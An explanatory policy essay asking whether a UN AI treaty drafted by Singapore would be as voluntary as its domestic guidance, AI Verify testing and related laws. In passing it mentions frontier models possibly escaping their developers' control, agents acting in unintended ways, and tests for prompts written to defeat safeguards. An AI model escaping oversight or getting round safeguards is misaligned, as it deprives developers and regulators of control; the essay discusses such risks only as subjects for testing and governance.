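# Would an AI treaty drafted by Singapore be as voluntary as its rules at home?

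## What a Singapore draft could be and how treaty strength is measured

Singapore's government steers AI companies mainly with guidance, technical standards and testing tools, and imposes few legal duties specific to AI. Much of the guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without legal penalty. In September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a world treaty. He told the United Nations General Assembly that states must "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

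As of early December 2026, no draft, concept note or UN resolution from Singapore on an AI convention had been found. Balakrishnan, the minister who raised the idea, was somewhat more tentative than the headlines. At an Asia Society discussion he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" According to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he cited the agreements on the law of the sea and on climate change as examples. The law of the sea convention has more than 300 articles and obliges its members to accept binding settlement of many disputes, while the climate convention is mostly general and leaves numerical targets to later agreements. It isn't clear from his other remarks which kind of treaty he has in mind. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) summarises them as a need for common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international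 institution.

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, followed with a more modest proposal. Interested countries would start a pilot incident-reporting scheme, telling one another about serious AI failures and near misses. He said the pilot would build confidence "before considering a wider framework" (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). He did not say whether that framework would be a treaty.

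### What "Singapore-drafted" could mean

If a text appears, people will call it Singapore's draft, which could mean a national proposal, a text Singapore wrote with a group of states, or a chair's text.

A national proposal is the simplest case. Singapore's officials write it and Singapore circulates it in its own name, so every word is evidence of what Singapore wants (or at least what it thinks it can get). But no other government has agreed to it, and some may object. Russia met such objections in November 2026, when it introduced a draft resolution on AI governance in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. That was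 a resolution, not a treaty, and Russia has opponents that Singapore doesn't have. Still, a state can win such a vote without the support of governments whose cooperation an AI treaty would need.

A group text is one that several states write and sign together. Singapore has already signed one about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September, and Singapore signed it along with the European Commission and 21 other countries. According to Garekar, the signatories want binding international oversight by governments in place of corporate self-regulation. An outsider can't tell which phrases came from Singapore, but its signature shows that a government with voluntary rules at home was willing to endorse a call for binding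 international oversight.

Singapore seems comfortable working this way. When a UN committee debated treaty practice in October 2025, Singapore's delegate aligned the country with a statement that Austria delivered for a group of states (Khng, 2025, *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng, Minister-Counsellor (Legal)*). In October 2026, Wong similarly advised that small cross-regional groups of interested countries take the lead on practical tools. A group text seems the most likely form for a Singapore draft.

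A chair's text comes later, after negotiators have put forward rival proposals. The chair merges these into a single document, which the delegations then negotiate. A Singaporean chair would draft the text, but other delegations would expect neutrality, so it would reflect the chair's guess about what they will accept. You could infer little about Singapore's own preferences from a weak clause in it. No treaty negotiation has begun, so there is no such chair for Singapore to hold yet. The nearest thing at the UN is a discussion forum, the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which next meets on 3–4 May 2027. In October 2026 the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its two co-chairs. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, so being small evidently doesn't rule a country out.

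### How a first draft becomes a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on the states that join it. It can be called a convention, covenant or protocol, as long as the states that negotiated it meant it to be binding. Making a treaty takes six steps, and drafting is the second.

A treaty begins with a mandate, in which a body with the authority to do so, usually the General Assembly for a UN treaty, opens negotiations, picks the forum and describes the subject. A mandate that covers only civilian uses of AI, for instance, excludes military systems before drafting starts. A state, a group, a chair or sometimes a secretariat then writes the first draft. Delegations go through it line by line, put square brackets around the words they dispute, and trade concessions. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "in accordance with national law" often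 get in at this point, because they let a government accept a sentence it dislikes.

States fix a treaty's final wording when they adopt it. Negotiators often try for consensus, but the default rule at an international conference is a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adopting a treaty does not bind a state to it. By signing, a government signals that it intends to join and takes on a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but for most purposes the state is not yet bound. A state usually gives its formal consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty then usually enters into force only when enough states have ratified it.

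A government can sign a treaty long before it is bound by it, and one with doubts can sign and never ratify. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). The European Commission did not ask member governments to approve "conclusion", the EU's equivalent of ratification, until 3 June 2025, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). That request took nine months even though the EU was an enthusiastic party with AI legislation of its own already in force.

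### Binding texts with weak duties, voluntary texts with exact ones

Balakrishnan named a specific kind of treaty, a framework convention, which is binding and sets principles and institutions but leaves the detailed duties to later treaties called protocols. Each protocol adds duties only for the states that join it, so a state may belong to the convention, attend all its meetings, and stay out of every protocol that would burden it.

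A framework treaty can still have substance. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) argues for a hybrid: a framework convention on AI with a wide scope that also contains specific obligations, and mechanisms to carry them out, on issues where states already converge. The paper concedes that this would be imperfect but argues that it may be the most tractable option. Frontier-risk advocates are the researchers, campaigners, officials and executives who want binding limits on the most capable models because of possible catastrophic harm. They are asking for duties on which governments may not converge at all, so a hybrid convention could set firm rules on incident reporting without limiting what companies may build.

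Soft law, the alternative to a treaty, consists of declarations, guidelines and standards that states or companies endorse without being legally bound. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, lists its advantages as flexibility, adaptability and speed. Most international texts on AI are soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes in this category the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which have 47 adherents, and the 2024 guide to AI governance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states to which Singapore belongs. Soft law can still have practical effects. The EU's binding AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and a non-binding General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created both the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

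Soft law can also be worded more firmly than many treaties. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, creates no treaty duties, but its signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent outside evaluation. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. The leaders of six countries signed the declaration on 9 November 2026, and ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Singapore was not among the first signatories, though the list remains open.

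National rules show the same pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 94 requirements phrased with "must" and finds most of them outside hard law. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding AI instrument of their own, so Singapore's preference for guidance is not unusual. The verbs in a draft are poor evidence of its strength, because a "must" in a guideline has no legal force and a "shall" in a treaty may not require anything specific.

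### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization*, a 2000 article by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, offers a better test. It divides the legal strength of an international arrangement into obligation, precision and delegation. Under its definitions, obligation means that a commitment legally binds the states that made it. Precision means that the rules spell out unambiguously what conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation means that the parties have given authority to another body, such as a court, an agency or an inspectorate.

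Each of the three measures is a matter of degree. Delegation is low where a treaty sets up a consultative body in which governments can bargain. It is moderate where an institution gathers information, monitors members or offers arbitration that they may disregard. It is high where the institution can issue binding judgments or exercise its own administrative power. The measures also vary independently, so rating each one only as high or low still gives eight possible combinations.

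The example below gives three versions of an invented sentence about pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities and failures before release. The first version belongs in a declaration and the other two in a treaty.

| Wording | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Developers are invited to run the tests in Annex A on each frontier AI model at least 30 days before release." | Low | High | Low |
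| "Each Party shall take appropriate measures to encourage the testing of frontier AI models before release." | High | Low | Low |
| "Each Party shall prohibit the release of a frontier AI model until the Agency's inspectors confirm that it has passed the tests in Annex A." | High | High | High |

The "appropriate measures" wording is legally binding, but a government could comply by doing as little as printing a leaflet. The voluntary "invited" wording may well change more behaviour, because if a company published its results, anyone could see which tests it had run and when. Only the "prohibit" wording stops a release, and even that depends heavily on the definitions. If the treaty doesn't specify which models count as frontier models, the "prohibit" wording doesn't deserve its high mark for precision.

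Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, grant that precise, binding obligations that involve a suitable third party have advantages, but observe that states and companies often prefer something softer. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies this reasoning to AI and identifies the drawbacks of hard law as lost freedom of action, lost sovereignty and rigidity. Softer agreements are quicker to conclude and give the parties time to learn, but they put less pressure on the parties to comply.

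A rigid treaty is a serious worry with AI in particular, because a list of tests that looks demanding when diplomats adopt it may be useless by the time states ratify it. One remedy is to let an agency update the annex that lists the tests. The treaty would then be less precise but delegate more, and a vague duty applied by a capable agency can turn out stricter than an exact duty that nobody applies. In a Singapore draft, the articles on any new institution would deserve at least as much attention as those on testing.

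Another limitation is that the measure covers how firmly a treaty binds its members, but not what it requires them to do. A treaty that obliged every member to file a two-page report by 1 March, with a tribunal to punish lateness, would score high on all three counts without making any AI model safer.

It is unclear whether Singapore's light regulation makes it acceptable as a drafter to both the United States and China, and whether the same habit would limit the strength of its draft. Acceptability matters most when states agree a mandate and choose a chair, while drafting habits affect the first text. If both are true, the two powers might welcome Singapore because they expect it to ask for little. But a government's rules for its own companies don't necessarily predict the rules it wants for foreign ones. Wong complained in October that what is known about the safety of frontier models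 comes from their developers, while governments and businesses elsewhere use them. A country in that position has a reason to want firm duties on foreign developers that it has never placed on firms at home.

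## What Singapore asks of AI companies: voluntary frameworks and testing tools

Singapore has no general law on AI. The government has issued guidance and testing tools, and it has recently signed agreements with individual AI companies. Singapore's officials have gained most of their experience in writing AI rules from these documents, so a treaty they drafted would probably borrow from them.

### The Model AI Governance Frameworks

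The oldest of the documents is the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that use AI. Singapore launched it in 2019, according to policy researcher Manoj Harjani's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2025). Official papers often give the date as 2020, when a revised edition came out. One example is *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI).

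The first two editions dealt with systems that classify or predict, such as a bank's credit-scoring model. Companies should be able to explain such a system's decisions and should make named people responsible for it. How closely a person supervises each decision should depend on the likelihood and severity of harm. In May 2024 Singapore added a companion framework for generative AI, which produces text or images. Incident reporting is one of its nine headings, so the pilot Wong proposed in October 2026 had a precedent in domestic guidance.

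The newest version covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026. The main advice, as MDDI (2026) summarised it in a parliamentary answer that May, is that companies should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drafted this version, took feedback from private companies and treats the result as a "living document", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

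The frameworks rate low on two of the three measures of legal strength. They are low on obligation because they are voluntary, and low on delegation because no outside body rules on whether a company has followed them. They rate somewhat higher on precision, though each company decides which of its AI agent's actions count as high-stakes.

### One company's AI Verify assessment

AI Verify is much more exact. It consists of a checklist, called the testing framework, and a software toolkit. IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator launched both as a trial version on 25 May 2022 and opened the code to everyone on 7 June 2023. An update on 29 May 2025 extended the checklist to generative AI. These dates come from the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, looks after the tools.

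The checklist has eleven principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, it lists outcomes to aim for, processes that should lead to them, and evidence that the company has carried out those processes. One transparency outcome is that users receive information about the system's purpose, limits and risks, "where possible". The process is to design an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A company can therefore answer "yes" because it has the document, whether or not any consumer has learned anything from it.

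AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) gives the example of an invented lender, ABC Company, and a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The company first chooses a report template, which determines the tests and checks it will need, as AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains. Its staff then load the model and a set of test data. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and recording the answers without examining the model's inner workings.

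ABC runs three technical tests. The explainability test ranks the factors that most affect the model's predictions, which include age, gender and race. The attached advice is that ABC can consider disclosing these factors to its stakeholders, or grouping them into broader categories if the details are confidential. Readers of a real report like this would presumably want to know why a lender's model used race at all.

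For the fairness test, ABC chooses both the sensitive attribute, gender, and the metrics. One metric is the false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a given outcome that are wrong. The rates for the two gender groups differ by 0.04 for one outcome and 0.01 for the other, where zero would be ideal. If ABC considers these gaps negligible and acceptable, the report recommends nothing further.

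The robustness test alters the test data to see whether the model remains accurate. Accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, and the report calls the drop large and suggests ways to retrain the model. The attached comments don't mention that ABC would get 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question by guessing at random.

ABC's staff also go through the process checks, which numbered 85 in the 2023 version and now number 106. They answer "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The items they have not done include assessing the system's risks in each use and monitoring for new risks after deployment. Under two principles, the report records only that "the company did not provide any reason."

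All of this is mock data, so it isn't evidence of how real lenders behave, but it does show that ABC receives advice when its answers are bad. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that there is "no pass or fail". ABC keeps the report and decides who else may read it. It has no duty to publish the report or send it to IMDA, and it can still use the model after a poor result. ABC could hire an outside tester, but the tool works just as well when a company tests its own model.

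The toolkit's technical tests cover only three of the eleven principles, so assessment under the other eight depends on paperwork. ABC supplies the test data, and data that favors its system would produce a favorable report. The technical tests are also for traditional models, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, so a company with a chatbot has to use the updated checklist with a different testing tool.

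It's hard to tell how many companies use AI Verify. The AI Verify Foundation had about 200 member organisations in 2025, according to its *What's next?*, but an organisation can be a member without having tested anything. Neither IMDA nor the foundation appears to publish a count of completed assessments. They may not have one, because anyone can download the software and run it without telling them.

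### Tests for chatbots, agents and frontier models

Project Moonshot, which the foundation launched in May 2024, tests applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It offers benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with scored answers, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke the system into misbehaving. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a sample true-or-false benchmark question on whether nasi lemak, which is a Malay dish, is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The project's partners included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Alibaba's research arm Damo Academy, and the American company DataRobot.

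Moonshot's core tests follow a set of voluntary guidelines called the Starter Kit and cover five risks:

- inaccurate or invented answers
- biased decisions
- undesirable content
- leaks of data
- vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the safeguards

These are sensible things for a hospital or a bank to check before it gives customers a chatbot. They are quite different from what frontier-risk advocates worry about, such as whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

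On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for agents. Companies can use it to check which tools an agent uses, what data it opens and what decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). The launch followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways. On the same day IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, finances and standing, and its approval lasts twelve months. Accreditation applies only to the testing firm, not to the AI systems it examines.

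Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, that researches how to evaluate advanced models. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release. IMDA has tested models from the outside. In November 2024, it and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries to test four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, for cultural stereotypes in languages other than English. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* describes the exercise.

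Singapore relies on the developers' consent for anything deeper. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 to work on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic signed one with MDDI in October and pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The day before the Anthropic agreement was announced, K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier companies for more transparency and cooperation. The government also appears to want early warning, judging by the headline of AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

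Memoranda like these usually create no enforceable duties, and a company that has signed one can start to share less whenever it likes. A small country can't easily secure stronger commitments alone, since a developer could respond to a strict demand by not offering its model there. A developer would find it harder to withhold its model from every member of a treaty.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

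IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn what happens when outsiders test AI applications in real use. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the ground rules, which were stricter than those of AI Verify. The application had to be live or about to go live. The tester had to be a separate organisation from the one that built or deployed it, and had to run technical tests on the whole application rather than review paperwork or test only the underlying model.

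Testing took place in March and April, and IMDA and the foundation published the findings on 29 May 2025. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for outsiders, and twelve kept a person involved in the process. Deciding what to test took substantial work. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with their industry's rules, and content safety. Off-the-shelf benchmarks were of little use except for content safety, so testers usually had to build datasets for each application.

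Participants preferred to have the answers marked by human reviewers or by a second language model. They liked the speed and flexibility of model judges but warned that they needed careful design and calibration against human markers. Human experts proved essential at every stage. "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust," said Shameek Kundu, the foundation's head, in EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

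The organisers learned more from the pilot about how to test applications than about how safe the applications were. The AI Verify Foundation summary does not include the number of applications, out of 17, that did badly. The participants were also volunteers, and a company that expects embarrassing results is unlikely to volunteer. The finding about datasets is awkward for a treaty because, if each application needs its own tests, a single annex of tests for all AI products would be of limited use. An annex might work better for a short list of dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

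The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Regulators may take part, at least as observers, to learn how testing works and inform their own requirements. But a company can keep regulators out, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

Participants in the pilot asked for industry standards on testing and for an accreditation scheme. Singapore proposed an international standard eleven months after the findings came out, and the accreditation scheme followed in October 2026. At least in testing, Singapore's voluntary experiments lead to firmer arrangements, though so far none has become compulsory.

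### The testing standard of April 2026

Singapore announced its standards proposal on 20 April 2026, at the start of a five-day meeting it was hosting for the AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend, including delegates from the United States and China, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

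The proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Two laboratories can currently both report that they red-teamed a model and mean quite different things. A common method would let testers repeat each other's work and compare results across systems. The text builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Sandbox, so Singapore is turning its domestic guidance into an international document.

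The official release calls the text the first international standard of its kind, which is a little premature. Tao (2026), in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, noted that it was yet to be confirmed. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives a fuller designation that includes AWI, for approved work item, an early stage of drafting, and TS, for technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

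Even a finished ISO document is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a treaty makes it compulsory. It describes how to run a test but may not set the score at which a developer must stop. Treaty drafters could still use it, because a clause requiring developers to test "in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-8" would be much more precise than one requiring "appropriate testing", and negotiators wouldn't have to write the method themselves.

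### Why the government prefers guidance

Ministers most often justify voluntary rules by saying that the technology changes quickly. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said in Davos in January 2025 that Singapore applied a "very light touch in terms of regulation" to stay flexible, according to Harjani. MDDI made the same point about agents in May 2026, answering that both their uses and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving.

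A related reason is that the tests are immature. When an MP proposed compulsory content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, MDDI replied in February 2026 that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing", and promised to update its policies as they matured. The pilot partly supports this, since even specialist firms had to create much of their test data as they went along. A law that required companies to pass unreliable tests could impose costs without making anyone safer. But tests may stay immature for as long as the models keep changing, in which case waiting for better tests would delay firm rules indefinitely.

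In the meantime, GovTech, the state's technology agency, has been experimenting with agents in public services. MDDI (2025) told parliament that these trials were a way to learn to use agents responsibly. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* describes the general approach as a move from "reactive regulation" to "proactive preparation".

Investment is another reason to avoid legislation, though ministers seldom cite it. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, the May 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, is largely about making the country an AI hub. It reports that more than 70 leading companies have set up AI centres in Singapore, names Google DeepMind among the laboratories with a base there, and lists a "stable regulatory environment" among the country's attractions. Harjani puts private AI investment in Singapore at $7.27 billion between 2013 and 2024, the tenth-highest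 total of any country. IMDA, which writes much of the AI guidance, is also responsible for developing the digital economy, so the wish to attract AI companies very likely has some effect on how it regulates them.

The last reason is trust. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She said the industry would never have grown without that assurance, and that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). She added that the safeguards for AI were still taking shape.

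Teo's comparison with aviation is a good argument for safeguards but an odd one for making them voluntary. Airlines can't opt out of safety rules, and nobody would feel reassured if an airline assessed its own aircraft and kept the report private. If Teo means the comparison seriously, the current guidance is a step towards compulsory rules.

### High-risk uses and the missing trigger

Harjani questions whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough, given the risks of some AI applications. He is especially worried about deliberate attacks, such as someone fooling a self-driving car or a face-recognition lock. He also observes that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence, preferring problems it could deal with at the time. He was writing in 2025, before Singapore's foreign minister started talking about a convention.

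In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, an MP who chairs the opposition Workers' Party, asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary code for AI agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI did not name a trigger, but said it would monitor how each sector used agents, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework as necessary.

In July, Alex Yeo asked at what thresholds high-risk AI would warrant regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as hiring. MDDI (2026) listed three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It cited existing laws on online scams and faked election material, and the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which covers unfair hiring. It promised timely action where existing measures proved inadequate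 and it could design a suitable response, but did not commit to requiring human oversight. When Cai Yinzhou asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

The July reply also gives the clearest official account of what voluntary guidance is for. According to the reply, guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy, which would make them a trial for possible rules.

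The official reply is fairly convincing for everyday harms. Under the Workplace Fairness Act, which was still upcoming at the time of the July reply, an employer who discriminates would be breaking the law whether or not software made the decision, so a separate AI statute would add little. The reply is less convincing for frontier models, because laws of this kind mostly apply after someone has misused a system or suffered harm from it, and a government that fears a catastrophe would want the developer to run tests beforehand. None of the ministry's three considerations concerns how capable a model is, so there is also no capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which extra duties begin.

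The government's position may be shifting. By 6 October 2026 Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to the headline of CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). A month later Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). It isn't clear whether any of this will be compulsory.

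### Traits to look for in a treaty text

Five habits recur in Singapore's domestic approach. The table gives an example of each and the form it might take in a treaty.

| Trait | Example from Singapore | Possible form in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Optional adoption | Companies may ignore the Model AI Governance Frameworks | "Parties are encouraged to", or firm duties found only in optional protocols |
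| Self-assessment | A company answers its own AI Verify checks | Developers or states report on themselves, and nobody else verifies the reports |
| Shared tests | Project Moonshot and the proposed ISO/IEC standard | An annex of common tests, or a reference to international standards |
| Industry co-writing | Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies consulted on AI Verify | Seats for companies on the body that writes or updates the tests |
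| Revision by stages | The pilot led to a proposed standard and an accreditation scheme | A pilot phase, a review conference, or duties that start later |

Optional adoption and self-assessment would weaken a treaty almost by definition. Having industry help with the drafting could strengthen or weaken it, because developers know their models best but also have the most to gain from easy tests. Shared tests would make the text more precise, and a binding treaty could use them as readily as a voluntary one.

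Revision by stages is the hardest to judge from a first draft. A treaty that makes voluntary reporting compulsory after three years is a serious proposal, but one that commits its parties to "consider further measures as appropriate" could remain at the first stage indefinitely. To tell them apart, a reader can look for a date or an event that starts the next stage.

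## Where Singapore passes binding law on technology

Singapore's AI policy is light-touch, as its ministers say, but not because the government dislikes regulation in general. In related fields, it licenses companies, orders the removal of online posts and threatens offenders with prison. It can also legislate quickly. Parliament passed one recent technology law five weeks after the bill was introduced, and another after three weeks.

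Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call Singapore's AI approach "quasi-regulation", in which the government influences companies without formal rules. They admit that this may look odd beside its "regulatory enthusiasm in other fields", but stress that the government can impose legal measures quickly if it sees a need. Companies presumably know this when they read its guidance. A voluntary treaty clause would have no such threat behind it, so guidance that works in Singapore could achieve much less internationally.

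### Falsehoods, online abuse and critical systems

The best-known binding law is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019. Any minister can order a person or platform to attach a correction to a statement, or to take it down, if the minister judges that it is false and that acting is in the public interest. The recipient must comply first and can appeal later, eventually to the High Court. Someone who knowingly spreads a falsehood that endangers, for example, national security or public health faces up to five years in prison, or ten if they use a bot or fake account to spread it faster. Ministers have used the law against opposition politicians, and critics object that it lets ministers decide what is false. MDDI (2026) told parliament in May that the misinformation laws also cover harms from AI output.

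The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which protects individuals, was introduced on 15 October 2025 and put to a final vote on 5 November (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill*). It names 13 kinds of harm, and a new Online Safety Commission is starting with five of the most common and severe, including doxxing and image-based child abuse (Mothership, *S'pore's online harms agency to start on Jun. 29*). Victims can ask the commission for help, and they can also sue, in some circumstances even the platform (Squire Patton Boggs, *Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill*). MinLaw's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026) lists those with responsibilities as people who post harmful content, run online spaces or operate platforms. The list does not include companies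 that only build the image generator used to make an abusive picture.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2018, by contrast, imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind services such as power, water and banking, must assess their risks, undergo regular audits and report incidents. In May 2026 the cybersecurity authorities warned the heads of these operators that frontier models might have made their defences inadequate. The government was reviewing the owners' standards and obligations, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence* (2026). Singapore was considering tougher binding rules because of frontier AI, but they would apply to the operators that might be attacked, not to the companies whose models might help the attackers.

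A newer law regulates the data centres that AI runs in. In October 2026 parliament voted to require a licence for any data centre with a critical IT load of at least 3 megawatts (CNA, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, 2026). The Singapore government had presented the bill in May mainly as a way to raise sustainability standards. The law shows that the government will write a numerical threshold into technology law when there is something easy to measure, though this threshold has nothing to do with what a model can do.

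### The 2024 election law

The law closest to AI is the ban on digitally altered footage of election candidates. MDDI introduced the bill on 9 September 2024 and parliament passed it on 15 October. Josephine Teo called it a carefully calibrated response, as Chin reported in *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections* (2024). The law took effect on 22 January 2025, a few months before a general election.

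Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish something in Singapore, or cause its publication, when all of the following are true:

- The publication happens during the election period, which runs from the writ that calls the election to the close of polling.
- The content is or includes online election advertising, and the publisher knows this or ought to.
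- It shows a candidate, in sound or pictures, saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would probably, and reasonably, believe it.
- Someone made it wholly or partly with digitally generated or manipulated content.

The bill can cover edits even when they leave a candidate's words unchanged. One of its examples is a video that inserts a long pause between two sentences the candidate really spoke. Another moves a genuine speech about building public housing "on this land" from a vacant plot to a temple. The bill mentions generative AI only as an example of digital means, so a crude edit made in ordinary video software is just as illegal. It has no express exception for satire or labelled fakes, although a prominent enough label might stop people from believing the footage.

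The bill exempts election news from authorised news agencies and private or domestic messages between individuals, and regulations can add further exemptions. An accused person has a defence if they prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they didn't know the footage was false and had no reason to think it was.

The Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, can order content removed through "corrective directions". These can go to individuals and social media services, and internet access providers may have to block the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*. A candidate can ask for a direction, but lying in the request is an offence under election law.

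| Who | What they did | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Published banned content | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Social media provider | Ignored a direction without reasonable excuse | S$1 million fine |
| Anyone else | Ignored a direction without reasonable excuse | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |

The large fine is for the company that can remove a fake from most people's screens. The developer of the software that made the fake has no duties under this law. The ban also applies only during the election period, which in 2025 lasted from 15 April to 3 May. The same video posted in March would not have broken this law.

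The best-known removal orders of the 2025 election campaign concerned posts by foreigners, not deepfakes. In late April the authorities told Meta to block Singapore users from seeing several Facebook posts that they considered election advertising by foreigners. The 2024 bill had extended the Returning Officer's powers to such advertising, so it seems to have been useful, though not for its main purpose. There is no widely known removal order or prosecution under the deepfake ban itself. One election isn't enough to tell whether the ban deterred people or whether few would have made convincing fakes anyway.

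### Financial guidelines that banks can't easily ignore

Some Singapore rules fall between statute and voluntary guidance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risks. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect a year later, with phased implementation, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms should make clear who is accountable for AI and manage its risks throughout its use, in proportion to their seriousness. Firms also remain accountable for AI they obtain from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

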